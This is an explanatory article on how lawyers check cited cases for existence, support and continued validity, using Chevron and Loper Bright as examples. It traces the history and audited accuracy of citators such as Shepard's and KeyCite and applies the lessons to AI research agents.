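# What lawyers' checking of cited cases teaches about AI research agents

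## Precedent, overruling and the three checks a citation needs

A legal citation supports a statement about the law by referring to its source, such as a court decision, a statute or a regulation. In the United States and other countries whose legal systems descend from England's, judges' written opinions make up much of the law, and courts expect lawyers to name the earlier decisions that support their arguments. Before relying on a decision, a lawyer has to confirm that it exists, that it says what the lawyer claims, and that no later court or legislature has undone it. Lawyers have worked at this for more than two centuries, and AI systems that search, read and write cited reports on their own need the same checks.

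### Why courts follow earlier decisions

A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts must or may follow. The doctrine of following precedent is called stare decisis, Latin for "to stand by things decided". Its main benefit is predictability, because similar cases are decided alike and people can plan around a rule that will probably still be there next year. In a 1932 dissent quoted in the National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions*, Justice Louis Brandeis argued that in most matters it is more important for a rule to be settled than to be correct. The drawback is that mistakes last, and courts only rarely correct them. The National Constitution Center reports a Library of Congress count of about 232 cases between 1810 and 2020 in which the Supreme Court overruled its own precedents.

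Whether a precedent binds a judge depends on which court issued it. A Supreme Court decision on federal law binds every lower court. Most federal courts of appeals cover a region called a circuit, and their decisions bind the trial courts in it. Outside the circuit, those decisions are only persuasive, so a judge may adopt their reasoning or ignore it. Nearly all courts of appeals also forbid a later three-judge panel to overturn an earlier panel's ruling, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *How Much of the Regulatory State is Safe Post–Loper Bright?* State law also varies, so the rule in California may differ from the rule in New York, as Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) note in *LegalBench*, a set of legal reasoning tests for language models.

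Only an opinion's holding, the point of law the court actually decided, is binding. Background, asides and hypotheticals, which lawyers call dicta, can be persuasive but are not binding. The same is true of separate opinions by judges who dissented or who agreed for different reasons. A holding can be narrow. In *Yanez Piedra v. Blanche*, an immigration case, the government argued before the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit that one of the court's earlier decisions settled the matter. The court disagreed in August 2026 because the earlier decision depended on a differently worded statute. The court had also once ruled on the right statute, but in an unpublished opinion, and unpublished opinions do not bind it.

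### The rise and fall of *Chevron*

One case, *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984), can illustrate most of what follows. In 1977 Congress told states with dirty air to require permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. Four years later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let those states treat a whole plant as one source, as though a single bubble covered it. A company could then replace one machine without meeting the permit conditions, provided the plant's total emissions did not rise. Environmental groups sued, and a federal appeals court in Washington set the regulation aside. The Supreme Court restored it.

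They did so with a two-step test. A judge first asks whether Congress has spoken directly to the question at issue. If it has, the judge follows what Congress said. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the judge asks only whether the agency's reading is permissible, even if the judge would have read the words differently. *Chevron* therefore contains a general method for reviewing agencies and a separate ruling that the EPA's reading of one phrase in one statute was lawful. The method made the case famous, and federal courts cited it more than 18,000 times in forty years, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

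On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court abandoned the *Chevron* method in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a dispute over fishing regulations. The decision rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 statute that tells courts to decide "all relevant questions of law" themselves. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "Chevron is overruled," but just before that sentence he wrote that the ruling did not call into question earlier cases that used the method. Their holdings that particular agency actions were lawful still stand as precedent, "including the Clean Air Act holding of Chevron itself". He reasoned that a court's reliance on *Chevron* shows at most that it decided the earlier case wrongly, and error alone does not justify overruling a precedent about a statute.

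### How to read a case citation

A full citation to the 1984 decision looks like this:

> *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. NRDC, Inc.*, 467 U.S. 837, 842–43 (1984)

The names are the parties, with the Natural Resources Defense Council shortened to its initials. "U.S." stands for the *United States Reports*, the official series of Supreme Court decisions; 467 is the volume and 837 is the page on which the case begins. The numbers 842–43 are the pages that support the particular statement, and the citation ends with the year. The parentheses don't name a court because the series prints only Supreme Court decisions. The citation for the appeals court ruling in the same dispute, 685 F.2d 718 (D.C. Cir. 1982), must name the court. It refers to volume 685 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, page 718, and "D.C. Cir." stands for the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit.

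The same decision can have several citations. A database copy of the Supreme Court's *Chevron* opinion, printed in October 2015, lists seven, from rival publishers and specialist series. Case names are less dependable than citation numbers. In the official text of *Chevron*, the environmental group is the Natural Resources Defense Council in the title but the "National" Resources Defense Council where the justices cite the appeals court ruling. A checker that matched names alone might reject a valid citation.

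### How a case loses force

Reversal happens within a single lawsuit, when a higher court undoes a lower court's judgment. The 1982 appeals court ruling against the EPA can still be read in volume 685, but it has had no force on that point since the Supreme Court reversed it. Reversal concerns the result. The Supreme Court said in *Chevron* that it "reviews judgments, not opinions", so a higher court can reject a lower court's reasoning and still uphold the outcome on other grounds.

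A court overrules a precedent in a different lawsuit from the one that set it. In 2024, a decision in a case between different parties ended the rule announced in the case over the EPA's bubble, without reopening the original dispute. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) uses a strict working definition of overruling, which requires a later court to announce that the earlier ruling has lost its binding force. It excludes cases that a later court merely distinguished (found different on the facts or the law), limited or discredited.

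Legislatures can also displace a precedent. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co.* (2007), the Supreme Court read the time limit for pay discrimination claims narrowly. In 2009 Congress rewrote the statute so that each unequal paycheck restarts the time limit. Congress could also have ended *Chevron* deference by statute; the Supreme Court acknowledged this but saw no reason to wait for Congress to act. Changes made by statute are easy to miss because a new law can make a decision ineffective before any judge has written about the change.

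A precedent can also erode slowly. Over four decades the Supreme Court confined *Chevron* mostly to regulations and rulings that agencies had made through formal procedures, refused to apply it to questions of great economic and political significance, and after 2016 stopped deferring under it altogether. The 2015 database copy is headed "Caution", a signal of possible negative treatment by later courts. Yet lower courts still had to apply the case, as the Court conceded in 2024 when it described them as bound by "even our crumbling precedents". A lawyer would have been wrong to drop *Chevron* in 2015 because of the warning, and also wrong to keep citing it out of habit in July 2024.

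"Overruled" describes what happened to a point of law, and a case may contain several. The federal government's table, the Government Publishing Office's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014), marks many entries "in part" and a few "limited". *Olmstead v. United States*, a 1928 wiretapping case, appears twice, overruled in part by one 1967 decision and then outright by another the same year. The compilers warn that some overrulings "must be deduced" from related cases, so people can disagree about them. For example, the table lists *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation, as overruled by *Gayle v. Browder*, a 1956 case about buses in Montgomery, and does not mark that overruling as express. Many people would instead name *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954).

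### Citing *Chevron* today

A careless brief might still contain this:

> A court must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Chevron*, 467 U.S. at 842–43.

The case is real and those pages do set out the rule, but it has not been the law since June 2024. A careful writer who needs the old rule as history puts it in the past tense and adds what happened next:

> For forty years, courts deferred to reasonable agency readings of ambiguous statutes. *Chevron*, 467 U.S. at 842–43, *overruled by Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, 603 U.S. 369, 412–13 (2024).

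The Fourth Circuit does much the same in *Yanez Piedra*, describing the old duty to defer in one sentence and reporting its end in the next. A court can also cite an authority that has lost its force to prove a fact about the past. In a footnote to *Loper Bright*, the justices cite a 2022 appeals court decision to show that judges had been sidestepping *Chevron*, and they note in the same line that a later ruling abrogated the decision, or took away its force.

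A cautious checker may be more tempted by the opposite error of treating everything connected to *Chevron* as overruled. A writer who needs the EPA ruling can still cite *Chevron* for it, with a note that *Loper Bright* overruled the deference rule but not this holding. The same goes for later cases decided under *Chevron*. A study cited in the Harvard Law Review essay found a little over 750 appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013 that upheld agency action at *Chevron*'s second step. The overruling also did not extend to neighboring doctrines. Courts still defer, within limits, to an agency's reading of its own regulations, a rule known as *Auer* deference. *Loper Bright in Action* (2025), an outline from the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights (OCWR), describes this rule as "still good law".

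It is unclear how firmly those 750 decisions stand. The Fourth Circuit set out three possibilities in a footnote without choosing one. The older rulings might bind courts to the agency's interpretation generally; they might protect only the specific agency action that a court had already upheld; or judges might have to weigh each ruling afresh under the Supreme Court's usual factors for keeping or discarding a precedent. *Yanez Piedra and Statutory Stare Decisis After Loper Bright* (2026), a commentary from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, notes that the Supreme Court has yet to settle the matter. The Court had a chance to do so in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, but vacated the Sixth Circuit's decision at the parties' request. The Harvard Law Review essay uses that decision as one of its two main examples, under the case's earlier name, *Tennessee v. Becerra*. The essay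 was accurate when it appeared, but a reader who took the example from it now would be citing a vacated judgment.

### The three checks

The *Chevron* example separates three questions that people often run together.

An existence check confirms that the cited source is real and that the citation leads to it. A support check confirms that the source says what the writer cites it for. A validity check confirms that nothing later has withdrawn, overruled or weakened the source on that point. A precedent that passes the validity check is good law on that point.

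| Statement and citation | Existence | Support | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts must defer to reasonable agency readings (*Chevron*) | Pass | Pass | Fail since June 28, 2024 |
| The EPA could lawfully treat a whole plant as one source (*Chevron*) | Pass | Pass | Survives *Loper Bright*; later changes to the statute still need checking |
| *Chevron* deference violates the Constitution (*Loper Bright*) | Pass | Fail | Does not arise |
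| Any rule, cited to an invented case | Fail | Impossible | Impossible |

The mistake in the third row is easy to make. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Chevron* deference violates the separation of powers, and his words appear in the same official document as the Court's opinion, but he wrote them in a separate concurrence. The Supreme Court majority rested its decision on the 1946 statute. A single wrong word can also leave a quotation unsupported by its source. Roberts wrote that mere reliance on *Chevron* cannot "constitute" a special justification for overruling a case, but the Americans for Prosperity Foundation commentary quotes him as writing "substitute".

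The three checks require different work. Lawyers can usually confirm that a case exists by looking it up. To check that it supports a claim, they have to read it, sometimes at length. To check that it is still valid, they need other documents, because a 1984 opinion doesn't record that the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. Lawyers use citators for this, which are indexes that list the later decisions citing a case and how they treated it. The result of a validity check can also change between the day a lawyer drafts a brief and the day a judge reads it.

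### Research agents

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, chooses what to search for, reads pages, follows leads and writes an answer with citations, often with little supervision. The person who asked usually sees only the finished report, where a citation looks the same whether or not anyone checked it. The lawyer's three questions apply to each citation: does the source exist, does it say what the report claims, and has anything since undone it? Outside law, a journal may retract a study, an agency may revise a statistic, or a standards body may replace a standard.

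Agents run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, which may not be true. Output that reads as fact but has no basis in the world or in the documents supplied is usually called hallucination. Its best-known legal form is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case that does not exist, and courts have penalized lawyers for filing them. Hallucination also includes false claims about real cases. Zhang and colleagues gave a model the text of *Garland v. Washington*, a 1914 decision, and asked which case it overruled. The model named *Miles v. Graham*, which the opinion never mentions. *Miles* is a real case, so the answer would pass an existence check. But the Supreme Court decided *Miles* in 1925, eleven years after *Garland*, so *Garland* could not have overruled it.

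A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents and the model answers from them. This helps most with existence, since the fetched documents are real, and it gives the model text to quote for support. It helps much less with validity unless the software also fetches later documents that affect the ones it found. A search for the rule on deference to agencies can return *Chevron*, or one of the thousands of opinions that cited it before the Supreme Court overruled it in June 2024, and a model could summarize any of them faithfully and still get today's law wrong.

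## How citators are made and how lawyers use them

A court opinion cites earlier decisions, but it doesn't show which later decisions cite it. Samuel Linn, who compiled an index of Pennsylvania cases, pointed this out in 1857, according to *Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law* (Ogden, 1993), a history of legal citation indexes. Citators list those later decisions, usually with a label for how each court treated the case.

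### From notebooks to databases

Two hundred years ago American lawyers kept track of discredited cases in private notebooks. Simon Greenleaf, a lawyer in Gray, Maine, learned that this could fail when he built an argument on an English decision and the court told him it no longer had any authority. He began collecting such cases and published his list in 1821. It had about 600 entries, according to the Library of Congress' *Simon Greenleaf and the First American Legal Citation Index* (2022). One early reviewer welcomed the book but found at least 400 cases missing, and doubted that any one person could keep such a list complete. The reviewer also complained that Greenleaf did not always record which point in a case had been challenged, a weakness that the warning signals in today's citators often share.

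Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who sent Greenleaf his own lists, wanted the index to show how much later judges had weakened each case, because they often doubted or narrowed a case without overruling it. In 1818 he had suggested marking each entry with a letter, such as D for doubted and O for overruled. Publishers took most of the century to adopt the idea. By then nobody could compile such an index from their own reading. According to an 1895 study, a lawyer would have had to read 200 pages a day, 300 days a year, to keep up with the new American reports.

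Linn kept the job manageable by covering only Pennsylvania. For each case, he listed every later Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision that cited it, and in a second part he quoted what the court had said about the cases it had weakened. He counted a case as overruled only if the court had used that word. Shepard's later followed a similar rule, so as of 1993 its Supreme Court volumes still did not mark *Plessy v. Ferguson* as overruled, though the federal government's table does.

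Frank Shepard was a law book salesman in Chicago, not a lawyer. His company dates its first citator to 1873, though Ogden found evidence for 1875. The citator consisted of columns of numbers on gummed paper, which an office boy could cut up and paste into the margins of the law reports. The slips didn't show how later cases had treated the earlier one, so a lawyer had to look up every citing case to learn whether it mattered. Ogden considers the early product mediocre and credits its success to Shepard's persistence. Other compilers published one volume and stopped, while he extended a uniform format from state to state and kept issuing supplements. By 1903, three years after his death, the company had added letters to show treatment and small numbers to identify the point of law. Two lawyers in Dublin, Texas, had offered both features in 1892.

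William Adair, a former Shepard's executive, gave an invented entry as an example in *Citation Indexes for Scientific Literature* (1955). Some of its lines, with explanations added, look like this:

```
101 Mass 210        the case the lawyer starts from
  e  130 Mass  89   a later court explained it
  d  192 Mass  69   a later court distinguished it
  a  281 U.S.  63   the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed it
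```

Computers eliminated the page-turning long before they eliminated the delay. Lexis, one of the two big legal databases, introduced the online service Auto-Cite in 1975, but it covered only what had happened to a case within its own lawsuit. Lexis's rival, Westlaw, put Shepard's online in 1980. Subscribers could then read a new opinion within days or even hours, but might wait months for Shepard's to list the cases it cited. A Shepard's vice president told Ogden that the staff could not match points of law until West, Westlaw's publisher, had written headnotes, the numbered summaries printed above an opinion. That usually took about three months.

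The parent company of LexisNexis bought Shepard's in 1996, and West launched its own citator, KeyCite, in 1997, according to the legal technology blog Dewey B Strategic. Szymczak's *The Great Citator Debate* (1999) describes a public debate at which West's representative said that KeyCite had been in development for years before West faced losing Shepard's, and that the company wanted a citator as current as its database. Shepard's and KeyCite have long dominated the market, according to LawSites' *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024). The third main US citator is Bloomberg Law's BCite, which Dewey B Strategic says cost a rumored $600 million to build.

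### The same index for science

Eugene Garfield was working on a project to index medical literature when Adair wrote to him about Shepard's in March 1953. Garfield proposed a similar index in *Citation Indexes for Science* (1955). He said he wanted to stop scientists from citing fraudulent, incomplete or obsolete data because they had not seen the criticism of it. As a trial, he went through more than 500 articles in one journal and found 23 that cited a well-known 1946 paper by Hans Selye on how the body adapts to stress. Several of the 23 listed the paper without referring to it in the text. Garfield's firm published the *Science Citation Index* in 1963.

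He borrowed the list of citing documents but not the treatment labels. The letters in his sample entry showed the kind of document, such as a review or an original article, but not whether the author accepted Selye's findings. A scientist could use such an index to find possible criticism, but would still have to open each article to check. Lawyers using Shepard's gummed slips had been in much the same position.

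### How a later decision becomes a warning

Each new opinion may affect dozens of older ones. LexisNexis collects opinions from about 1,200 sources, and software finds the citations in each one and links it to the cases it cites. Attorney-editors then read the opinion and label its effect on earlier law, according to *Shepard's Citations Explained by the Experts*, a LexisNexis interview with two product managers. The managers said the team had worked on more than 428,000 cases that year. Other staff correct mistaken citations and audit samples of the work.

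West described a similar division of labor in 1999. A program looked for wording that suggested negative treatment and moved those opinions up the editors' lists. It was right only about half the time, but the editors also read the remaining opinions. In *Your Efficiency is Our Priority*, a promotional video from Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, a KeyCite editor says a person has to do the labeling because judges express the same thing in different ways. Both publishers advertise human reading as a feature, so their descriptions show how they intend the work to be done. Independent audits are needed to show how often the labels are right.

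Some newer citators rely more on software. *Bad Law Bot Finds Bad Law* (Blackman, 2013) describes a tool from the research company Fastcase that searched opinions for negative citations to older cases and flagged those cases. LawSites reports that two companies with new citators in 2024, vLex and Paxton AI, disagreed about whether human editors are necessary. The nonprofit Free Law Project (2025) began work toward an open citator by testing whether AI could detect when one Supreme Court opinion overrules another. Its test set of about 1,000 opinions included 149 known to have been overruled.

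A new opinion can appear in a citator before anyone has judged how it affects earlier cases. According to West's 1999 account, KeyCite listed new cases as soon as they were loaded, and editors added appeals and reversals within four hours. The editors aimed to label a new case's effect on other cases within 24 to 48 hours, but this could take three or four days when courts were busy or the decision was a landmark. LexisNexis promised treatment labels "within hours of receipt" in *Case Law & Shepard's Editorial Process* (2013). The longest delays may affect the most important warnings, because landmark decisions can do the most damage to older cases.

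Shepard's gives every label a color. The definitions below paraphrase LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal Indicators and Analysis Phrases*, a 2020 guide for users:

| Label | What the later document does | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled by | Expressly overrules or disapproves all or part of the case | Red |
| Abrogated by | Overrules or departs from it in effect, without saying so | Red |
| Questioned by | Doubts that it still holds after some later event, such as a new statute | Orange |
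| Criticized by | Disagrees with it, perhaps without any power to change its force | Yellow |
| Distinguished by | Finds the facts different or applies the law differently | Yellow |
| Followed by | Relies on it | Green |
| Explained by | Interprets or clarifies it | Blue |

The overall signal reflects the most negative treatment a case has received, so one overruling is enough for red even if a hundred courts had followed the case. KeyCite likewise displays the most negative treatment at the top of the document, using a red flag when at least one point is no longer good law and a yellow flag for less serious negative treatment. Thomson Reuters' *Be confident your case is built on good law* also lists a red-striped flag for cases that a court has overruled only in part, and a blue-striped one for cases on appeal to a federal appeals court or the Supreme Court.

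The color of a Shepard's signal can depend on which opinion a remark appears in. If a court says that an earlier decision abrogated a case, Shepard's treats the remark as a reason to question the case and marks it orange. If the same remark appears in a separate concurring opinion, the signal is a neutral blue, according to LexisNexis' *Shepard's Editorial Phrases Alphabetical List*. Concurrences aren't binding, but a concurring judge may be right, and a reader who saw only blue would miss the warning.

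### What a missing signal means

*Shepard's Signal vs. Westlaw KeyCite* (2026), published by LexisNexis, compares the two main citators on 1,000 cases from a single search for "admissibility of evidence". KeyCite had no flag on 77.3% of them, while Shepard's had no signal on only 1.3%. The gap mostly reflects what each company chooses to mark, although LexisNexis presents it as a point in its own favor. KeyCite has no flag for a case that later courts only followed or explained, while Shepard's gave 72.1% of the sample a green or blue signal. The red rates were close, at 2.4% for KeyCite and 2.6% for Shepard's, but the two services may not have marked the same cases red.

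A case is therefore unflagged on KeyCite when the editors have recorded no negative treatment of it. Dozens of courts may have relied on it, or none may have cited it. Blackman warns that a case can lose its force before any later opinion cites it, so a program that reads citations would find nothing. The editors may also not yet have reviewed a new decision that treats the case negatively. Or a legislature may have changed the law, as with *Ledbetter*.

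Indirect damage to a case is harder to detect. If case A relies on case B for a point of law, and case C later overrules B without mentioning A, a citator that records only direct treatment has no warning to attach to A. West added KeyCite Overruling Risk in 2018 to flag such cases, and Shepard's has a similar feature called At Risk. These warnings are inferences that no judge has yet confirmed, so a lawyer still has to work out whether A could stand on other grounds.

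### The cite-checking routine

The steps have changed little since printed volumes, though each now takes less time.

1. Find a starting case through a database search, a textbook or a digest, which is a subject index of decisions. Adair called the citator a tool of secondary research because it is useful only once the lawyer has a case to look up.

2. Read the opinion. This covers the existence and support checks. The lawyer should also note which headnote covers the point, since the citator can filter by headnote.

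3. Open the citator report. In Westlaw a lawyer can type "KC:" before the citation, and in Lexis "shep:", according to Jenkins Law Library's *Case Verification*. The report separates the case's own history on appeal from its treatment in other lawsuits. A reversal on appeal may end the inquiry.

4. Read the negative citing decisions that deal with the point at issue. KeyCite's star ratings help with the order: in 1999 four stars meant more than a page of discussion and one star meant a brief mention. For each decision, the lawyer needs to know what it rejected and whether its court has authority over the court that will read the brief.

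5. Run the check again just before filing. Both publishers offer alerts for changes in a case's status, and since about 1990 software has been able to pull every citation out of a draft and run them all through a citator.

*Chevron* shows why the fourth step matters. It deserves a red warning under either publisher's definition, but its ruling on the EPA's bubble survived *Loper Bright*. A lawyer who looked only at the color would discard that ruling. Vanderbilt University advises law students more generally that negative treatment may concern a different issue, and that they can find out only by reading the later cases.

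Lawyers need to read the decisions behind yellow signals for a different reason. Shepard's uses the same color for open criticism and for distinguishing a precedent, which courts do all the time, often because the facts differ in some ordinary way. A court in another state can also criticize a decision without affecting its force at home. Lawyers therefore can't drop every yellow case without losing many good authorities, or ignore yellow without eventually missing a serious warning. KeyCite and Shepard's both link the signal to the passage or decision behind it, which makes the reading quicker. Westlaw also generates an AI summary of the negative treatment, but the lawyer still has to judge whether that treatment concerns the point the case is cited for.

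Ogden tells how Jerry Giesler, later a famous defense lawyer, lost one of his first cases by relying on a decision that a higher court had reversed. The judge took him aside and told him, "Always Shepardize your case." Giesler had never heard the word. He later kept two sets of Shepard's, one at the office and one at home.

### Invented cases inside the databases

A citator's editors assume that a case cited in a court's opinion exists. That was a safe assumption until June 22, 2023, when Judge Castel of the federal trial court in Manhattan sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for relying on cases that an AI system had made up. He attached one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.," to his order as an example. The copy carried a watermark with an instruction not to cite or quote it as legal authority.

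Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text anyway. In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a law librarian who was watching the databases that night reports that the publishers' systems added links to the citations inside the fake opinion, and those links led to other fake cases. Within a few days, both companies had added disclaimers and replaced the text with an image that readers could view but not search or click.

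The mistake is easy to understand because citator software recognizes a citation by its form, and an invented case can have a valid-looking volume number, reporter and page. Once the text is in the database, a search can return it alongside real decisions, possibly without the warning that surrounded it in the original order. An AI agent that retrieved it would have a real document from a reputable source but would still be relying on a case that no court decided.

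A fake case can also have a real citation number. Both databases have occasionally linked an invented name to the unrelated decision published at that volume and page. Someone checking quickly can mistake the working link for proof that the invented case exists. If the citator counted the link as a citation, it would also list an irrelevant citing reference for the real case.

By June 2026 both publishers' standard practice was to leave false citations in the court's opinion, because they are part of the record, but not to link them. Westlaw placed a notice at the top that the document discussed unverified citations, probably AI-generated, that were not the court's own. Lexis was introducing a notice with a pink triangle, and planned to tell readers whether each false citation was an invented citation, an invented name on a real citation, or a false quotation or holding attributed to a real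 case. On June 5, 2026, a search for the notices found 889 cases on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw, so the two companies evidently do not cover or flag exactly the same cases.

The quarantine seems to have worked for Varghese. The UNC librarian found only one later court that had cited it, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, in a 2026 opinion that disciplined a lawyer and warned about fabricated cases. Neither database linked the citation. But the notices cover cases in which a court discussed the suspect citations, and the librarian points out that at least one judge has also cited invented authority. If a judge relies on a fabricated case, the opinion may enter the database without a notice, and the next lawyer to find the citation will see that a court relied on it.

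## Audits of how accurate citators are

Publishers encourage lawyers to trust citators. One Shepard's slogan was "Is it good law? Shepardize and be sure," according to Kristina Niedringhaus's 2019 review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work. Testing that promise means reading the later opinions, deciding what each one did to the earlier case, and comparing the answer with the publisher's label. This is slow work, and the few people who have done it found many errors.

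### The first comparisons

When KeyCite was new, reviewers mostly compared its coverage with that of Shepard's. LLRX's *New Shepard's vs. KeyCite* (1999), for instance, looked at whether each service listed unpublished decisions, law review articles and treatises that cited a case. William Taylor compared the two services for completeness, currency and accuracy in the *Law Library Journal* in 2000. By accuracy he meant whether a service correctly identified every later opinion that hurt a case's validity or persuasiveness. Kirschenfeld (2016), in *Yellow Flag Fever*, points out that this measure is closer to recall, the share of real problems that a checker finds. A service could have high recall and still raise many false alarms.

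Taylor and others who compared the two services in those years concluded that each had its own strengths and weaknesses, and that careful researchers should use both. The publishers responded in print. Using both helps only if the services tend to fail on different cases, which the early comparisons did not establish.

### Hellyer's 357 citing relationships

In 2018, Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published the most thorough audit. He looked up 73 published decisions from January 1984 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, in Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. He found 357 citing relationships (one later opinion citing one of the 73) that at least one service had labeled negative. He then read the citing opinions and judged the treatment himself.

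Lawyers can reasonably describe the same passage in different ways, so Hellyer often accepted more than one label. He also marked some relationships as ambiguous because experts might disagree about them. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), which later used his annotations to test language models, reports 329 relationships with the ambiguous ones left out. In one of its examples, an Illinois bankruptcy court wrote in 1990 that the rule in *In re Matthews*, a 1984 Ninth Circuit decision, led to "unintended and inequitable results", and refused to follow it. The label in Hellyer's data is "not followed", but "criticized" would also be a fair description.

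Shepard's failed on 33% of the negative relationships between cases, KeyCite on 38% and BCite on 72%, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026). A service failed if it left out the relationship, labeled it positive or neutral, or marked it negative but described it wrongly. With the last kind of failure, a lawyer would still have seen some warning, so the share of negative relationships that Shepard's gave no warning about may be lower than 33%.

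All three services agreed that there was negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 relationships (15%), and they agreed on the type of treatment in 40 (11%). Hellyer collected only relationships that somebody had flagged, so he left out the routine citations that all three services treated as harmless. Including those would make the agreement rate much higher. BCite's poor results also lower both figures.

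Most of the treatment was mild. Demir and Canbaz obtained the full citing opinion for 239 of the relationships, and "distinguished by" was an acceptable label for 132 of them. Only 30 involved a case that a court had overruled, reversed or otherwise deprived of force. In another 10, a service had wrongly reported negative treatment. In one of these, the later court had rejected a party's overbroad reading of *Kail v. Heckler* (1984) without criticizing *Kail* itself. Missing an ordinary "distinguished" label usually does little harm, so the overall failure rates may overstate the danger to clients.

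Hellyer showed the results to the three publishers before publication and answered some of their criticisms in the article. Some readers thought he was substituting his own opinion for the editors'. He replied that the services contradicted each other on almost 90% of the negative labels, and argued that if this was only a difference of opinion, the publishers shouldn't present the labels as fact. Filevine, a legal software company that sells a rival citator, quotes him in its *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026) as writing that citators can be "reliable or they can be idiosyncratic, but they can't be both". Hellyer's reply is persuasive, though two services can also disagree because they define their labels differently. Different definitions can't excuse a service that has no record of an opinion at all, but Jotwell reports that the omissions in his sample involved unpublished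 cases, which usually matter less. Hellyer found that the editors' analysis of what an opinion had done was a bigger problem than their failure to find opinions.

### How one wrong label leads to others

The Supreme Court later overruled four of the cases in Hellyer's data. Each of the three services mislabeled at least one of them as something other than overruled, and one service mislabeled three. These errors are the most likely to hurt a lawyer, but there are too few of them to rank the services.

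Hellyer traced how such errors spread to other labels. Suppose the Supreme Court overrules case A in case B, but an editor records this as "distinguished", so A keeps a yellow signal. Years later, another court cites B in passing as its reason for not relying on A. An editor who checks A's history finds no overruling and may record the new opinion as one more mild disagreement. Software that automatically flags cases relying on overruled ones could also miss case D, which relies on A, until someone marks A as overruled.

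Kirschenfeld gives a real example of a label that doesn't show what weakened a case. In 1975 a federal trial court in Ohio listed *Brandenburger v. Thompson*, a Ninth Circuit decision, among cases that had accepted a theory for awarding legal fees to people who sue in the public interest. The court then noted that the Supreme Court had disapproved the theory in *Alyeska Pipeline*. KeyCite used the label "disagreed with by". A lawyer would think an Ohio trial judge had taken a different view, which could not affect a Ninth Circuit decision, and might well move on. Shepard's used "questioned by", which its definitions reserve for doubts raised by some later event.

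*Brandenburger* was one of 17 cases in which Shepard's and KeyCite identified the same opinion as the most negative but described its effect in different words. After reading the opinions, Kirschenfeld judged the Shepard's description accurate in 11 cases, the KeyCite description in 9, and neither in 2. He accepted that the sample was too small to settle which service was better.

### What Hellyer's sample leaves out

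Hellyer's sample included only relationships between cases that at least one of the three services had flagged, so his study can't show how often all three miss the same negative treatment, such as an overruling. His failure rates therefore probably understate how much negative treatment each service misses.

In *Romer v. Evans* (1996), the Supreme Court treated parts of *Davis v. Beason*, its 1890 decision about voting rights, as no longer good law. UMKC School of Law's *Introduction to Online Legal Research (Westlaw and Lexis)* warns students that *Davis* may have been overruled in effect for many years before *Romer* without Shepard's recording it. It advises them to read any decision that questions or criticizes a case, even if no court has used the word "overruled".

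A 2013 check from outside the main citators was less alarming. Staff at Fastcase took 3,800 cases that its Bad Law Bot program had identified as negative and looked up their KeyCite flags. KeyCite had a red flag on 3,465 and a yellow flag on 227, leaving 108, or about 3%, without a flag. Some of the 108 may have been false alarms by the program. The program looked for standard phrases such as "overruled by", which human editors should also find easy to spot, so the check is weak evidence of how well KeyCite catches subtler negative treatment. The check also counted flags on whole cases, so a case with a red flag passed even if KeyCite had missed several other negative opinions about it.

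Hellyer's sample also came from one court in one month, so the five-point gap between Shepard's and KeyCite might not hold up elsewhere. The services have changed too; West introduced its Overruling Risk warning in the year his article appeared. No independent researcher seems to have repeated the audit on the current versions, and the 2018 figures are still the best available.

### Why counting signals does not measure accuracy

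Most of the newer comparisons come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. LexisNexis, which owns Shepard's, has compared it with KeyCite every year since 2021. For its 2025 study, *Study Confirms Shepard's Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite*, the company searched for insurance and construction cases from 2003 to 2023 and took the first 1,000 that appeared on both platforms. Shepard's had a signal on 96.2% of them, and KeyCite had one on 17.9%. As with the company's 2026 comparison, much of the gap exists because KeyCite has no flag for positive or neutral treatment.

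The researchers compared the signals with each other but not with what the courts wrote, so they did not measure accuracy. A useless citator that marked all 1,000 cases green would have scored better than Shepard's on this count.

The totals for the most serious warnings were again close. KeyCite marked 35 of the cases as no longer good law and Shepard's marked 32, but the number of cases marked by both could be anywhere from 0 to 32.

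Filevine has the opposite interest, since it gains if lawyers think both established services are unreliable. John Rizner, who led the development of its citator, looked up *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel* on both platforms and filtered for negative treatment in published opinions. Westlaw listed 28 opinions and Lexis listed 13, and he put the overlap at about 41%. That percentage fits if 12 of 29 different opinions appeared on both lists. In that case, Westlaw had all but one of the opinions on Lexis, and a lawyer using only Lexis would have missed 16. But this is a single case, and nobody has reported how many of those 16 mattered.

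Filevine also tested the two services on cases in which a later court had expressly found that one earlier opinion overruled another. The services did not always agree even on these, according to TechBuzz News (2026). It reported in July that Filevine was preparing a larger benchmark covering all fifty states. That benchmark could fill the gap since 2018 if Filevine publishes the cases and lets outsiders check the labels.

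### Using two citators

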